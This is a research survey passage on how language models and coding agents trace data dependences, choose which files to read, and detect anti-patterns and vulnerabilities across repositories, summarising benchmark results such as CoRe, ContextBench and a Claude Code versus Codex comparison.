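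Their explanation for the difference between the two concepts is also untested. They propose that a model needs to see the whole codebase to judge coupling but can judge cohesion from local signs, such as two methods using the same field. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. The coupling prompts had no method bodies, and their noise consisted of whole extra classes. Noise did worsen performance on open-ended cohesion, with the 70B model's Rand index falling from 0.44 to 0.25.

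It therefore makes sense to ask the model about a named pair or class instead of asking for every problem in a module, and to use a dependency graph to remove irrelevant classes first.

### How a wrong data flow can look right

The coupling test asks only which classes belong together. Following a value from line to line is a separate task, and a model can go wrong on it within a single short function. This one is made up:

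```python
1  def export_rows(request, user, database):
2      table = request.query["table"]
3      print("Requested table:", table)
4      if user.is_admin:
5          table = "all_orders"
6      else:
7          table = "own_orders"
8      return database.run("SELECT * FROM " + table)
```

Line 2 reads text that the visitor controls, and line 8 builds a database command from a variable with the same name. Reporting that the visitor can insert their own database command would be wrong, because one of two fixed values always replaces the visitor's text before line 8.

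A model could raise the false alarm by matching the name `table` on lines 2 and 8 without checking the lines between them. It could also account for the overwrite on line 5 but miss the `else` branch, and conclude that the visitor's text survives for non-administrators. Without lines 6 and 7, that conclusion would be correct. In a real project, the lines that overwrite the value may be in another file.

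Line 8 has a data dependence on lines 5 and 7 because it uses their values, but it has no data dependence on line 2. Lines 5 and 7 have a control dependence on line 4, which determines whether line 5 or line 7 runs. Information flow combines data and control dependence, so `user.is_admin` influences the command on line 8 even though no line copies its value there.

### Tracing dependences inside one function

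*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these three relations. It used 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines in C/C++, Java and Python, taken from programming competitions and similar collections. The functions were chosen to call nothing outside the standard libraries, so all the evidence was in the prompt. A program proposed the correct answers, and at least two of the researchers checked each function, each spending 37 minutes on it on average.

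The models had to say whether one variable or line affects another and, if so, give the full chain of direct links between them (a trace). In a separate task, they had to list everything that affects a given variable or line. The cases where the correct answer was "no" were deliberately confusing, and usually involved a variable assigned shortly before the one it appeared to affect, or in the same loop.

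The next table shows results for seven of the models on a subset of 1,584 questions. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | False data dependences, of 381 | Real data dependences found, of 209 | Of those, traced correctly | Real information flows found, of 291 | Of those, traced correctly | Complete lists of data sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 197 | 189 | 279 | 200 | 49% |
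| OpenAI o3 | 14 | 194 | 179 | 262 | 152 | 42% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 13 | 163 | 146 | 218 | 123 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full) | 30 | 170 | 139 | 216 | 115 | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 179 | 144 | 213 | 116 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 188 | 129 | 238 | 65 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 181 | 180 | 81 | 220 | 47 | 3% |

The first column of numbers is the closest these studies come to directly counting reports of data flows that do not exist. GPT-4o, from 2024, reported a data flow in 37% of the cases where there was none, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, did so in under 4%. All ten models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better, at least on functions this short.

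When a model spotted a data dependence, it usually traced it correctly too. The paper's "correct trace rate", 70% for o4-mini, makes this less obvious because it counts missed dependences as failures along with badly traced ones. The appendix defines the rate as a share of the dependences a model asserts, but the percentages only work out as shares of all the real ones. In the C/C++ questions, for instance, o4-mini's 75.36% is 52 of the 69 real dependences. It found 53, so it got only one trace wrong.

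Information flow was harder, and the models' traces went wrong in different ways. Roughly a quarter of the links in GPT-4o's traces connected things with no dependence between them, compared with under 4% for o3 and about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini still got 79 of its 279 traces wrong, so most of its errors must have been skipped steps. In the example above, skipping steps would mean linking line 4 to line 8 without naming line 5 or 7, which is a partial detection.

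The lists of sources show the same pattern. On information flow, 95% of the sources that o4-mini listed were correct, but it listed only 52% of those it should have. Complete lists are hard to produce for information flow because a target had 17 sources on average, compared with 7.7 for data dependence and 4 for control dependence. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 17 sources right would produce a perfect list only 42% of the time.

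The same arithmetic suggests that accuracy should fall as chains get longer. Xie and colleagues do not measure this directly, because they group their results by features of the function rather than by number of links.

### What makes a function hard to trace

The number of conditions (`if`, `while` and `for`) mattered most for traces. The correct trace rate differed by 24 to 45 percentage points between functions with few and many conditions, depending on the model, but by only 9 to 16 points between the shortest and longest functions. When a `return` or `break` could cut a path short, the share of complete source lists fell by up to 22 points.

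These comparisons are between different functions, and functions with many conditions also tend to be longer and contain longer chains. Models did worse on such code, but the comparisons don't isolate the cause.

The order of the code also mattered. In a loop, a later line can affect an earlier one on the next pass. F1 dropped by up to 49.5 points when the source came after the target, and Claude 3.7 had the largest drop. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards reading from left to right. Claude 3.5 did no better when they added a worked example of backward dependence to the prompt, so unfamiliarity with the rule is probably not the explanation.

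Two other findings come from controlled changes to the prompt, which makes them firmer:

- Cutting the file down to the function in question improved scores by up to 5.7%. The files had at most 300 lines, so even a modest amount of irrelevant code did some damage.
- Asking for a yes-or-no answer without a trace gave higher precision and lower recall. Models asked for a trace were more inclined to say that a dependence existed, which matters for attempts to reduce false alarms by demanding a path.

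The test conditions may have held the models back. Xie and colleagues capped every answer at 2,048 tokens and gave Claude 3.7 only 1,024 tokens for thinking. That is little room to work through a 100-line function with nested loops.

### Definition-use chains and program slices

*Code Comprehension in LLMs* (Hiremath, 2026), a master's thesis at Saarland University, reports far worse results, mostly because of the model it tested, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B Instruct. Hiremath chose this small model partly because its training data included some Kotlin code. The 88 test programs were new Kotlin snippets covering 22 programming concepts at four levels of difficulty, written for the thesis so that the model could not have seen them in training.

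One task was to build definition-use chains, which link each assignment to every later place that reads the assigned value. In the `export_rows` example, the assignment on line 2 reaches only line 3, while those on lines 5 and 7 reach line 8. Another task was backward slicing, which picks out every line that can affect a value at a given point. A slice for `table` on line 8 would keep lines 4 to 7 and drop line 3. A further task was to predict the program's output.

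Hiremath ran each prompt five times and counted a pass if any run contained at least one correct element. Even by this generous measure, the model passed on definition-use chains for only 24% to 34% of snippets, depending on the prompt style, and its median score on that task was 0. It passed on output prediction for 68% to 74% of snippets and on slicing for 95% to 98%, though naming one correct line of a slice is easy when the slice includes most of a short function.

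Some of the failures may have little to do with data flow. In most snippets, the model also did not identify any function call correctly, and Hiremath had to repair or discard malformed answers. A model that can't list a program's calls in the required format will not produce chains in that format either.

For output prediction, the pass rate fell from 76% at the easiest difficulty level to 68% at the hardest. For chains, the pass rates from easiest to hardest were 24%, 32%, 33% and 23%. Difficulty had no significant effect on the chain scores, probably because they were already low. The levels describe how intricate the data flow is, not how long the chain is. Across the tasks, the number of lines was the most consistent predictor of poor results. Asking the model to reason step by step, or showing it a worked example, did not reliably change the results for chains.

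In a pilot for the thesis, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, handled several more theoretical questions about data flow well but made more frequent errors on definition-use chains. Hiremath gives no scores for it.

### Older weaknesses and newer tests

An earlier study, *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (2024), found that code models recognised control dependence much better than data dependence. It suggests that control dependence has visible markers, such as the word `if`, while data dependence has none. In the CoRe results, GPT-4o still has a higher F1 for control dependence (77) than for data dependence (70), but o3 scores about the same on both (92 and 93).

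Training models on static analysis seems to have limited value, at least for older models. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025), models that were strong at writing code were poor at producing call graphs and data flow graphs. Extra training on such tasks improved their results on the simpler ones but not the complicated ones, and did not make the models better at coding.

*CoRE*, a 2026 benchmark by Gao, Peng and colleagues that is unrelated to CoRe, tested how well eight leading models could work through Python programs without running them. It checked whether a model gives consistent answers for different programs that do the same thing, and whether it knows the values at intermediate steps as well as the final output. The models were markedly inconsistent and showed what the paper calls superficial execution, so the benchmark includes a score that penalises shortcuts. *CodeSense*,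 which used recorded runs of real-world programs, also found a clear gap in performance on fine-grained questions about what code does. Step-by-step prompting narrowed that gap but did not close it.

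## Which files an assistant reads before it answers

The coupling and data-flow tests gave each model the relevant code. In a real project, an assistant has to find that code first, because the whole project rarely fits into one prompt. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from 51 open-source projects with a median size of 86,000 lines, or about 1.1 million tokens. Only 6% of the projects would fit into an input of 128,000 tokens, and the median project would exceed even a one-million-token limit. So the assistant has to search for files, or the product around it has to pick them by some rule, and either method can leave out a file needed to answer correctly.

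### Searching by words or by meaning

Many current agents search by text. They run a command such as `grep`, which lists every line containing a given string, and open the files that look promising. BM25 also matches text, but it ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

In the four-file example, an assistant that searches for `requests.get` will find `database.py`, but it has to choose that search term. If `run_query` instead called a helper named `fetch_row` from a private company library, a search for the usual blocking functions would find nothing.

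Embedding-based retrieval, also called dense or semantic search, matches code to a question by meaning. A model turns the question and each piece of code into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the tool returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can find code that shares no words with the question. But a question about asynchronous handlers that block is probably most similar to `handlers.py` and `reports.py`, since `database.py` contains nothing asynchronous.

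*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested BM25 and embedding search on descriptions of real code changes, where the right answer was the set of source files each change edited. For one change to the data library pandas, the better method depended on the query's wording. When the query described the faulty behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. When the query was the developer's original title, which included the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked the right file first.

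Embedding search had its largest advantage over BM25 on queries that lacked the code's rare identifiers. When a language model guessed likely identifiers and added them to the query, BM25 matched or beat embedding search in all four sets of Python queries. Merging the two rankings beat either one alone, and the team found no way to predict which method would do better on a given query.

Requests to find anti-patterns usually contain no identifiers (for example, "does anything here block the event loop?"). If Xue and colleagues' result applies to these requests, plain text search would do badly on them unless the assistant first guesses which names to look for.

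Embedding search ranked a test file first for 59% of the queries based on issue reports, compared with 34% for BM25, so an assistant that opens only the top few results may read mostly tests. Embedding models also cut off long inputs, so embedding whole files did worse than BM25 on the web framework Django. Splitting the files into 1,000-character pieces made embedding search do better than BM25.

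Other studies favour semantic search more clearly. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026), an agent with an embedding index answered 65.2% of questions about repositories correctly, while an agent that sent a subagent to search with `grep` answered 46.2%. But the subagent returned only a summary, which may have left out some of the evidence it found. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models trained to locate code also chose files better with semantic search than with `grep`.

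### Following imports and calls

Graph-based retrieval starts from one file and follows its imports, calls or inheritance links to others. In the example, `database.py` is two steps from `handlers.py`, by way of `service.py`, so a tool that returns only direct neighbours misses it. An import graph also contains the unused link from `reports.py` to `database.py`, which could lead a model to repeat the false alarm about `monthly_report`.

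In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, 30 editing tasks in a small Python web application and recorded which of the required files it opened. Paipuru classified ten of the tasks as needing files that shared no words with the task description. On those ten, Claude Code opened 76.2% of the required files on its own, 78.2% with a BM25 ranking in the prompt and 99.4% with a graph tool.

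The last figure makes the graph tool look better than it is. The prompt told the agent to read every neighbour that the tool returned, and the measure does not penalize opening irrelevant files. Text search could also have done better than Paipuru's classification implies. In one task, the agent had to add a parameter to a class in `base.py`, and the hidden file was `database.py`. Paipuru's graph shows `database.py` importing from `base.py`, so a text search for that import would have found it. The agent probably failed because it did not look for importers.

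Agents also often ignore graph tools. Claude Code skipped Paipuru's graph tool in 58% of the runs that offered it, despite an explicit instruction to use it. It never used the tool in the 30 runs on the ten tasks built around import chains. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports similar behavior in a pilot, where an agent with an optional call-graph tool mostly used `grep`. The paper also reports that a graph-based agent trailed a `grep`-based one by 23.7 percentage points at locating code. But the `grep`-based agents typically failed by stopping at the line that calls a function, without reaching the private function that does the work. This could explain the partial report on `show_orders`.

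### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures code search directly. It consists of 1,136 bug reports and feature requests from 66 repositories in eight programming languages, and each report or request has a human-made record of the code needed to resolve it. The team picked hard cases, including some whose fixes were scattered across a project.

Annotators started from the known fix and traced the functions, classes and data flows that it depended on, keeping as little code as possible. GPT-5 then had five attempts at a fix using only that code. If one attempt passed the project's tests, the selection counted as sufficient, and a second annotator trimmed it. If all five failed, two more annotators repeated the work and the three agreed on a final version. For 82 issues with more than one correct fix, the selections overlapped by 95% on average, so the result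 doesn't depend much on which fix the annotators started from.

Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had relied on. The team compared that list with the code that was needed and calculated recall and precision for files, blocks (functions and classes) and lines. The table shows results for five agents, all running GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks.

| Agent | Main way of finding code | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Block F1 | Issues resolved |
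|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.375 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file-browsing commands | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 0.285 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file-browsing commands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.190 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the repository | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 0.285 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 0.242 | 45.2% |

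The *ContextBench* team concludes that elaborate retrieval often does worse than a simple agent with a shell, and on F1 it does. (Agentless has a higher line-level F1, 0.376 against 0.312, but that figure seems to be calculated differently from the others. By the same method mini-SWE-agent would get 0.402.)

But the simple agent's lead comes from precision. SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus each listed more of the needed files than mini-SWE-agent did and resolved slightly more issues. For a cross-file anti-pattern, recall probably matters more, because an unnecessary file takes up some attention while a missing one can make the question unanswerable. Even the best agent left out 27% of the needed files.

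Agents sometimes open a file they need and then leave it off their list. In a separate comparison of four models on mini-SWE-agent, the share of needed code that the agent opened but left off its list was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 43% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2.

Three of the team's case studies show how searches go wrong:

- Agentless had to change when Django reports that two models share a database table. Going by the issue's mentions of models and tables, it picked five files from the code that defines models and five configuration files. The error came from `model_checks.py`, in a different directory, which Agentless never selected.
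- OpenHands had to fix a time-zone bug that affected Django's MySQL, SQLite and Oracle code. It searched for a function name that only the MySQL code uses. A directory listing showed the other two folders, and the agent even reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it fixed only MySQL.
- Prometheus, working on the Python library requests, read two methods of a dictionary class but not its constructor. Its fix passed the constructor a kind of value that it could not handle, and 26 tests failed.

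The OpenHands case is the closest to a partial detection. The agent found one of three parallel places and stopped.

These experiments tested agents on fixing known issues, not on detecting anti-patterns, so applying the results to anti-patterns is an inference. A bug report describes a symptom and often contains words to search for. A general request to review a design has neither, which would make detection harder. But text search works well for some anti-patterns. For example, an agent checking a method for Shotgun Surgery can find most of its callers by searching for its name.

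### Safeguards that agents did not look for

Yu and colleagues studied a similar problem in code writing, using a benchmark of 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. In each task, a model must replace a piece of code removed from a project, working from a description of what the code should do. The description never mentions security. To make the code safe, the model often needs information from another file, such as a permission rule or a check that similar code already performs. Two experts marked these safeguards for every task, so the team could record whether an agent had seen them.

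SWE-agent saw a relevant safeguard in 29% of its runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 27% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code saw one in 36% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5. The agents read between 127,000 and 204,000 tokens of code per run on average, but 71% of their search queries named something functional, such as a file format, and only 9% named a security concept.

Seeing the safeguard was associated with safer code. Runs that saw a safeguard and used it produced working code that resisted the test attack 34.5% of the time. The rate was 15.8% for runs that saw one but did not use it (41% of those that saw one) and 12.7% for runs that never saw one. Runs that found the safeguard may also have been better in other ways, so a controlled comparison gives stronger evidence. Given only the target file, six models produced secure code 12.6% of the time. When Yu and colleagues added exactly the safeguards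 and the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation, the rate rose to 24.8%. Missing evidence clearly did harm, but most attempts failed even when the models had it.

A case from the medical records system OpenEMR shows both problems. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because one page lacked a permission check. The correct permission appeared only in another page, `demographics.php`, while the neighbouring pages had misleading checks or none. Models that saw only the target file wrote no secure version in 18 attempts. Methods that retrieve similar or related code produced at most three secure versions, since they favoured the unprotected neighbours. A method that traced the request from its form to the database write found the permission rule and produced six. Giving the models the rule directly produced 12. In four of the other attempts, the code checked the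 permission only after processing the request.

Adding more code did not work as well as adding the relevant code. Filling the prompt with up to 128,000 tokens of the repository, starting from the target's directory, left the secure rate at 12.1%.

The 27–36% figure doesn't estimate how often agents miss evidence when they look for anti-patterns, because an agent that has to find missing permission checks will search for permissions. But agents probably still find what their search terms lead to, so they can easily overlook an anti-pattern that nobody named in the request. Even agents that look for vulnerabilities have trouble with large files and project-specific functions.

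### Files that the product skips

Sometimes the product excludes files before any search begins. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a Copilot feature, still in public preview in February 2025, that comments on proposed code changes. One test project was Allsafe, an Android app with deliberate security flaws. Copilot reviewed 117 of its 123 files and skipped the other six, including `AndroidManifest.xml`, with the note "Language not supported".

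The manifest declares an app's permissions and which of its parts other apps may start. A Java class that receives messages can look harmless on its own even when the manifest opens it to every app on the phone. Detecting this problem requires reading both files, and Copilot's review feature never read the manifest. Ask Copilot, a different feature, did find vulnerabilities in the same manifest when the researchers asked it to review the file, so the obstacle was probably the review feature's file filter.

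The skipped manifest explains only a small part of the poor result. Copilot made four comments on Allsafe, none about a known vulnerability, although several of the flaws were in files it had reviewed. It also reviewed all 174 Java files of WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training application, and commented only on a typing error.

GitHub has since announced in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) that Copilot code review now fetches related code and references through tool calls. In August, GitHub (2026) removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per review. According to its current documentation, Copilot reviews code in any language.

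According to GitHub, Copilot still doesn't review dependency files such as `package.json`, log files or SVG images. If an organisation has disabled the GitHub-hosted machines that gather project context and supplies none of its own, Copilot falls back to a more limited review. Two teams can therefore get Copilot reviews of the same code that are based on different files. None of the studies covered here repeated the 2025 test on the new version.

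### Cutting the input to fit

A tool can also paste in as much code as fits and drop the rest. If it pasted the example's files in alphabetical order and stopped after three, the prompt would lack `service.py`, the only link between the handlers and the database.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents 15 checks for code that hides its own failures, for example by reporting success after a failed save. Parris ran a rule-based scanner and a language model, minimax-m2, over the same company code.

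| Code examined | Model findings | Scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository (1,124 files, truncated prompt) | 0 | 3,297 |
| Folder `engine/runtime` (28 files) | 5 | 222 |
| Folder `api` (58 files) | 6 | 250 |
| Single file `critic_infrastructure.py` | 6 | 34 |
| Single file `deliberation.py` | 0 | 26 |
| Single file `startup.py` | 0 | 29 |

Truncation surely contributed to the result in the first row, since the model could not report on code it never received. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the model received the last two files in full and still found nothing.

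Nobody confirmed that every finding was a defect, and Parris notes that some of the flagged code may be intentional. The counts of 6 and 34 also exaggerate the gap, because the scanner's 34 findings in `critic_infrastructure.py` belong to only seven of the 15 checks, and the model failed the file on five of those seven. The table supports a narrower warning. An empty report on a large repository may mean that the model saw little of it, and a developer can't tell this from the report alone.

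### When no file name gives the pattern away

Selecting a few files by name and content is cheaper than pasting everything. *Can an LLM Detect Instances of Microservice Infrastructure Patterns?* (Duarte, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested this selective approach with MicroPAD, a tool that uses GPT-5 nano. Microservices are small programs that together make up one application. The nine patterns in the test are ordinary ways of deploying and connecting them, not anti-patterns.

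MicroPAD gives the model a list of the repository's file paths and prompts it to judge which files are likely to contain the pattern. That judgement makes up 70% of each file's priority, keywords 20% and embedding similarity 10%. The model then reads the top 20 files, cut off at 50,000 characters each. Duarte and colleagues compared the results with what contributors to 190 open-source repositories reported about their own projects.

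Across all nine patterns, MicroPAD found 32.8% of the reported instances, and 49.6% of its detections were correct. F1 ranged from 0.70 for running each service in its own container to 0.09 for third-party registration, in which a separate program records where services are running. Container setups usually have a file called `Dockerfile`, and the tool read files of that name repeatedly. For a service registry, the central list of running services, useful evidence would be configuration for products such as Consul or etcd, but MicroPAD mostly read generic files such as `mod.rs` and `Cargo.toml`, which are common in Rust projects.

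A pattern's F1 correlated strongly with the dominance of a single file name (r = 0.83), but the sample was only nine patterns. Common patterns also scored higher, partly because F1 rises with prevalence. A detector that always answered yes would get an F1 of about 0.52 on the container pattern and 0.20 on third-party registration. MicroPAD beat that baseline on four of the nine patterns. Distinctive file names are also more useful than frequent ones. When looking for deployment platforms, MicroPAD read `Makefile` more than any other file, but its F1 was only 0.42 because projects of every kind have a `Makefile`.

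Duarte and colleagues did not check file selection separately, so we cannot tell from the study how often MicroPAD read the wrong files and how often it misjudged the right ones. If the link between telltale files and detection also holds for anti-patterns, which is again an inference, those that span several files should be among the hardest to find. None of the four example files has a name that suggests a blocking call.

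## Claude Code and Codex searching whole projects for vulnerabilities

Most of the file-selection studies measured which files agents open while they fix or write code. Li and colleagues instead had agents search whole projects for defects. They compared Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, with five research tools built on language models and four static analysers. The two agents found the largest share of the vulnerabilities the team already knew about. On current code, most of Codex's warnings were right, but about four in five of Claude Code's were wrong.

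### How far security flaws can stand in for anti-patterns

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Vulnerabilities are convenient for testing because public records often describe where a flaw was and how developers fixed it, so researchers can check results without asking anyone to judge whether a class is badly designed. Many also resemble cross-file anti-patterns in that detecting them requires connecting separate pieces of code. In *RepoAudit*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged that 19 of the 25 weaknesses in the 2024 CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness, require tracing values along paths through the whole program, while the other six can be found by looking at one piece of code.

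Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of weakness. The three in C/C++ are never releasing memory, using memory after releasing it, and following a null pointer (a reference to nothing), which usually crashes the program. The other five are in Java. Four of them let an outsider's input end up in a file path, a system command, a web page or executable code, and the fifth is never closing a resource such as a file or database connection.

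The blocking call in the four-file example has a similar structure, because the code reaches a harmful operation without passing a guard. A detector that can trace one of these paths should have a fair chance of tracing the other.

The comparison with vulnerabilities does not hold for Shotgun Surgery, which has no harmful operation to search for, or for any smell that depends on a threshold. Memory errors also involve functions with well-known names, such as `malloc`, so an agent can begin by searching for those. Of the 40 real bugs that RepoAudit found in the main test by Guo and colleagues, 19 lay within one function and 21 crossed functions, but some of those 21 may not have crossed files. A poor result on vulnerabilities is therefore probably more informative about anti-patterns than a good one.

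### The research tools and how they work

Each of the five research tools gives a language model a fixed role in a larger procedure.

| Tool | What the language model does | What ordinary software does | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | Follows a suspicious value through one function at a time | Finds starting points and callers, checks the order of the steps | C/C++ |
| KNighter | Writes new rules for the Clang Static Analyzer | Runs those rules on the project | C/C++ |
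| IRIS | Labels the project's functions as sources or sinks, then reviews each path | CodeQL traces paths between them | Java |
| LLMDFA | Infers sources and sinks from a few examples and traces data flow | Supports the tracing | Java |
| INFERROI | Identifies which calls open and close a resource | Looks for routes on which nothing closes it | Java |

The four static analysers were CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer on its own.

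RepoAudit illustrates the reasoning behind such designs with a bug in the project sofa-pbrpc. The function `field2json` sets the pointer `json` to null and, if the condition `repeated` is false, returns it unchanged. Its caller, `parse_msg`, stores the result and uses it on the next line without checking whether it is null. When Guo and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all five functions in the example in one prompt, the model reported that almost every pointer was null.

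RepoAudit breaks the job into smaller questions:

1. A parser finds the line where `json` becomes null.
2. The model reads only `field2json` and lists the routes by which the null value can travel. It notices that the branch that fills `json` and the branch that returns it early need opposite values of `repeated`, so no single run can take both.
3. The null value leaves through the return statement, so the tool fetches the caller, `parse_msg`, and asks the model about that function alone.
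4. The value reaches an operation that uses it, which produces a candidate report.
5. A program checks that the steps occur in a possible order, and the model checks that the conditions in the different functions don't contradict each other.

The tool stops after four functions. The chain from `show_user` to `run_query` would fit within that limit, but with two more wrapper functions, the tool would stop before reaching `run_query`.

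General agents have no such fixed procedure. They choose their own searches and decide when they have seen enough. Li and colleagues ran the research tools with the models from their original papers and also with GPT-5.4, the model Codex used. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure around it.

### Finding vulnerabilities that were already known

The first test used 265 real vulnerabilities from published collections. In an earlier version of the study, which had no general agents and slightly fewer vulnerabilities, a tool got credit for reporting the vulnerable location in the code. The team measured recall but not full precision, because nobody had labelled the rest of each project as safe or unsafe.

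The table shows results from that earlier version, with the research tools running their original models. It omits KNighter and LLMDFA because they found nothing.

| Kind of flaw | Best research tool | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory never released (C/C++) | RepoAudit, 22 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory used after release (C/C++) | RepoAudit, 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pointer (C/C++) | RepoAudit, 4 of 14 | 0 | 0 |
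| Input in a file path (Java) | IRIS, 19 of 51 | 16 | 6 |
| Input in a system command (Java) | IRIS, 6 of 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Input in a web page (Java) | IRIS, 7 of 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Input in executable code (Java) | IRIS, 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource never closed (Java) | INFERROI, 31 of 50 | 5 | not tested |

The static analysers did very badly on C/C++, mainly because their rules did not cover the functions involved in the flaws. In one Linux example, a function allocates a network buffer with `dev_alloc_skb` and then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL's built-in rules cover standard allocators such as `malloc`, but not this one. Li and colleagues attribute 62 of CodeQL's 64 misses in C/C++ to mismatches of this kind, and all 64 of Semgrep's and KNighter's.

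LLMDFA shows that a language model can fail in the same way. It gives the model a few examples and prompts it to name likely sources and sinks, and the model tends to return functions that resemble the examples. This tendency accounts for 42 of LLMDFA's 44 misses. IRIS goes through all the functions that a project imports or defines, which probably explains much of its lead.

RepoAudit's misses had other causes, since the team had given it the exact functions to look for. Of its 37 misses, 13 came from misreading the order of execution in code with nested branches and jumps, and 11 involved several threads running at once. Most of the rest came from call chains longer than the tool follows and statements the model overlooked.

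In the current version, the two general agents, Claude Code and Codex, had the highest recall. The research tools also ran with GPT-5.4, so Codex's advantage over them cannot come from the model alone. An agent can look up an unfamiliar function during an analysis, while a tool that fixes its list of sources and sinks at the start can't recover if the list is wrong.

Some of the agents' lead may come from memorisation, though. The flaws were public, and fixes to the Linux kernel since 2019 are the kind of text that ends up in training data, so a model may recognise a function from a security report. The tests on current code are less exposed to this problem.

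### What changed when the agents knew the project's functions

When Li and colleagues also gave the agents descriptions of project-specific functions, Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

Most of the flaws the agents missed in this test were within their ability to recognise. They missed them because they did not know or find out what some function in the project does. The definitions were in the repository, which suggests that the agents read too little, but an agent could also have opened the definition and drawn the wrong conclusion. Recall alone does not show which happened.

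The help may also have hinted at where to look, because telling an agent that `dev_alloc_skb` allocates memory both explains the function and draws attention to it. A list of every function in the kernel that allocates memory would probably help less.

For anti-patterns, the equivalent would be a short project file listing which internal functions block, which ones write to the database, and so on. If `run_query` called a private helper named `fetch_row`, one line stating that `fetch_row` waits on the network would give an assistant enough information to judge every handler that calls it, directly or indirectly. Writing such a list takes little work for a small project, but somebody has to keep it current.

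### A missing release in a file of 17,000 lines

One missed flaw that Li and colleagues examined involves `nlmsg_new`, a Linux function that creates a message buffer, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. An agent has to read a file that long in pieces and choose which pieces to read.

A similar flaw, which may or may not be the same case, shows how little visible evidence such a flaw can leave in the code. Emamdoost (2019) proposed a fix for a function in the kernel's wireless code that creates a message with `nlmsg_new` and then tries to add a header. If adding the header failed, the function returned immediately without releasing the message. The fix replaced that return with a jump to the existing cleanup code, changing a single line at around line 13,644 of `nl80211.c`.

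All the evidence for that leak is in one function. It is hard to find because the kernel has a great many similar functions, nearly all of them correct, and an agent has to check each early return separately. A search for `nlmsg_new` would find the allocations, but it would not show which paths out of each function skip the release.

The US National Vulnerability Database labels even this leak "disputed" in its entry, *CVE-2019-19055 Detail*. The objection is that the code reaches the failing step only after an allocation has succeeded, so the failure is hardly relevant in practice. Answer keys for vulnerabilities are firmer than those for code smells, but they still involve judgement about whether a real defect matters.

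### Warnings on current projects

For the second test, the team ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, Vim, Jenkins and Keycloak. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these contain, so the team could not calculate recall. They labelled warnings as right or wrong and calculated the false discovery rate.

| Agent | Language | False discovery rate | Wrong warnings | Labelled warnings |
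|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | C/C++ | 9.09% | 2 | 22 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | Java | 31.82% | 7 | 22 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | C/C++ | 74.07% | 40 | 54 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Java | 81.82% | 63 | 77 |

(The counts in the last two columns are worked out from the percentages and from each agent's total number of false alarms, nine for Codex and 103 for Claude Code. No other whole numbers fit.)

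Codex was therefore correct in 35 of its 44 warnings, and Claude Code in 28 of its 131. Codex found more real flaws with a third as many warnings, although higher precision usually comes with lower recall. Claude Code isn't simply the weaker detector, because it had higher recall in the test with supplied functions, both before and after the help.

The study doesn't show whether the gap comes from the model or the product, because Claude Code and Codex differ in their instructions and tools as well as their models (Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4). Running both models in the same agent would have helped separate the two effects.

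Codex had the lowest rates of any tool in the study. The earlier version, in which the team checked 385 warnings by hand, gives the other tools' results with their original models.

| Tool | Wrong warnings, C/C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 65 of 67 | – |
| KNighter | 29 of 29 | – |
| IRIS | – | 101 of 107 |
| LLMDFA | – | 14 of 15 |
| INFERROI | – | 28 of 30 |
| CodeQL | 29 of 34 | 48 of 53 |
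| Semgrep | 12 of 13 | 37 of 37 |

These were samples of up to ten warnings per tool and project, from a much larger output. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project gpac alone, mostly because gpac's programmers don't check for null after calls that can't return null in the way the project uses them.

Checking 355 warnings took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes each, according to the paper's current version. At that pace, a developer would spend around half an hour checking Codex's warnings for each real flaw found, and around two hours checking Claude Code's.

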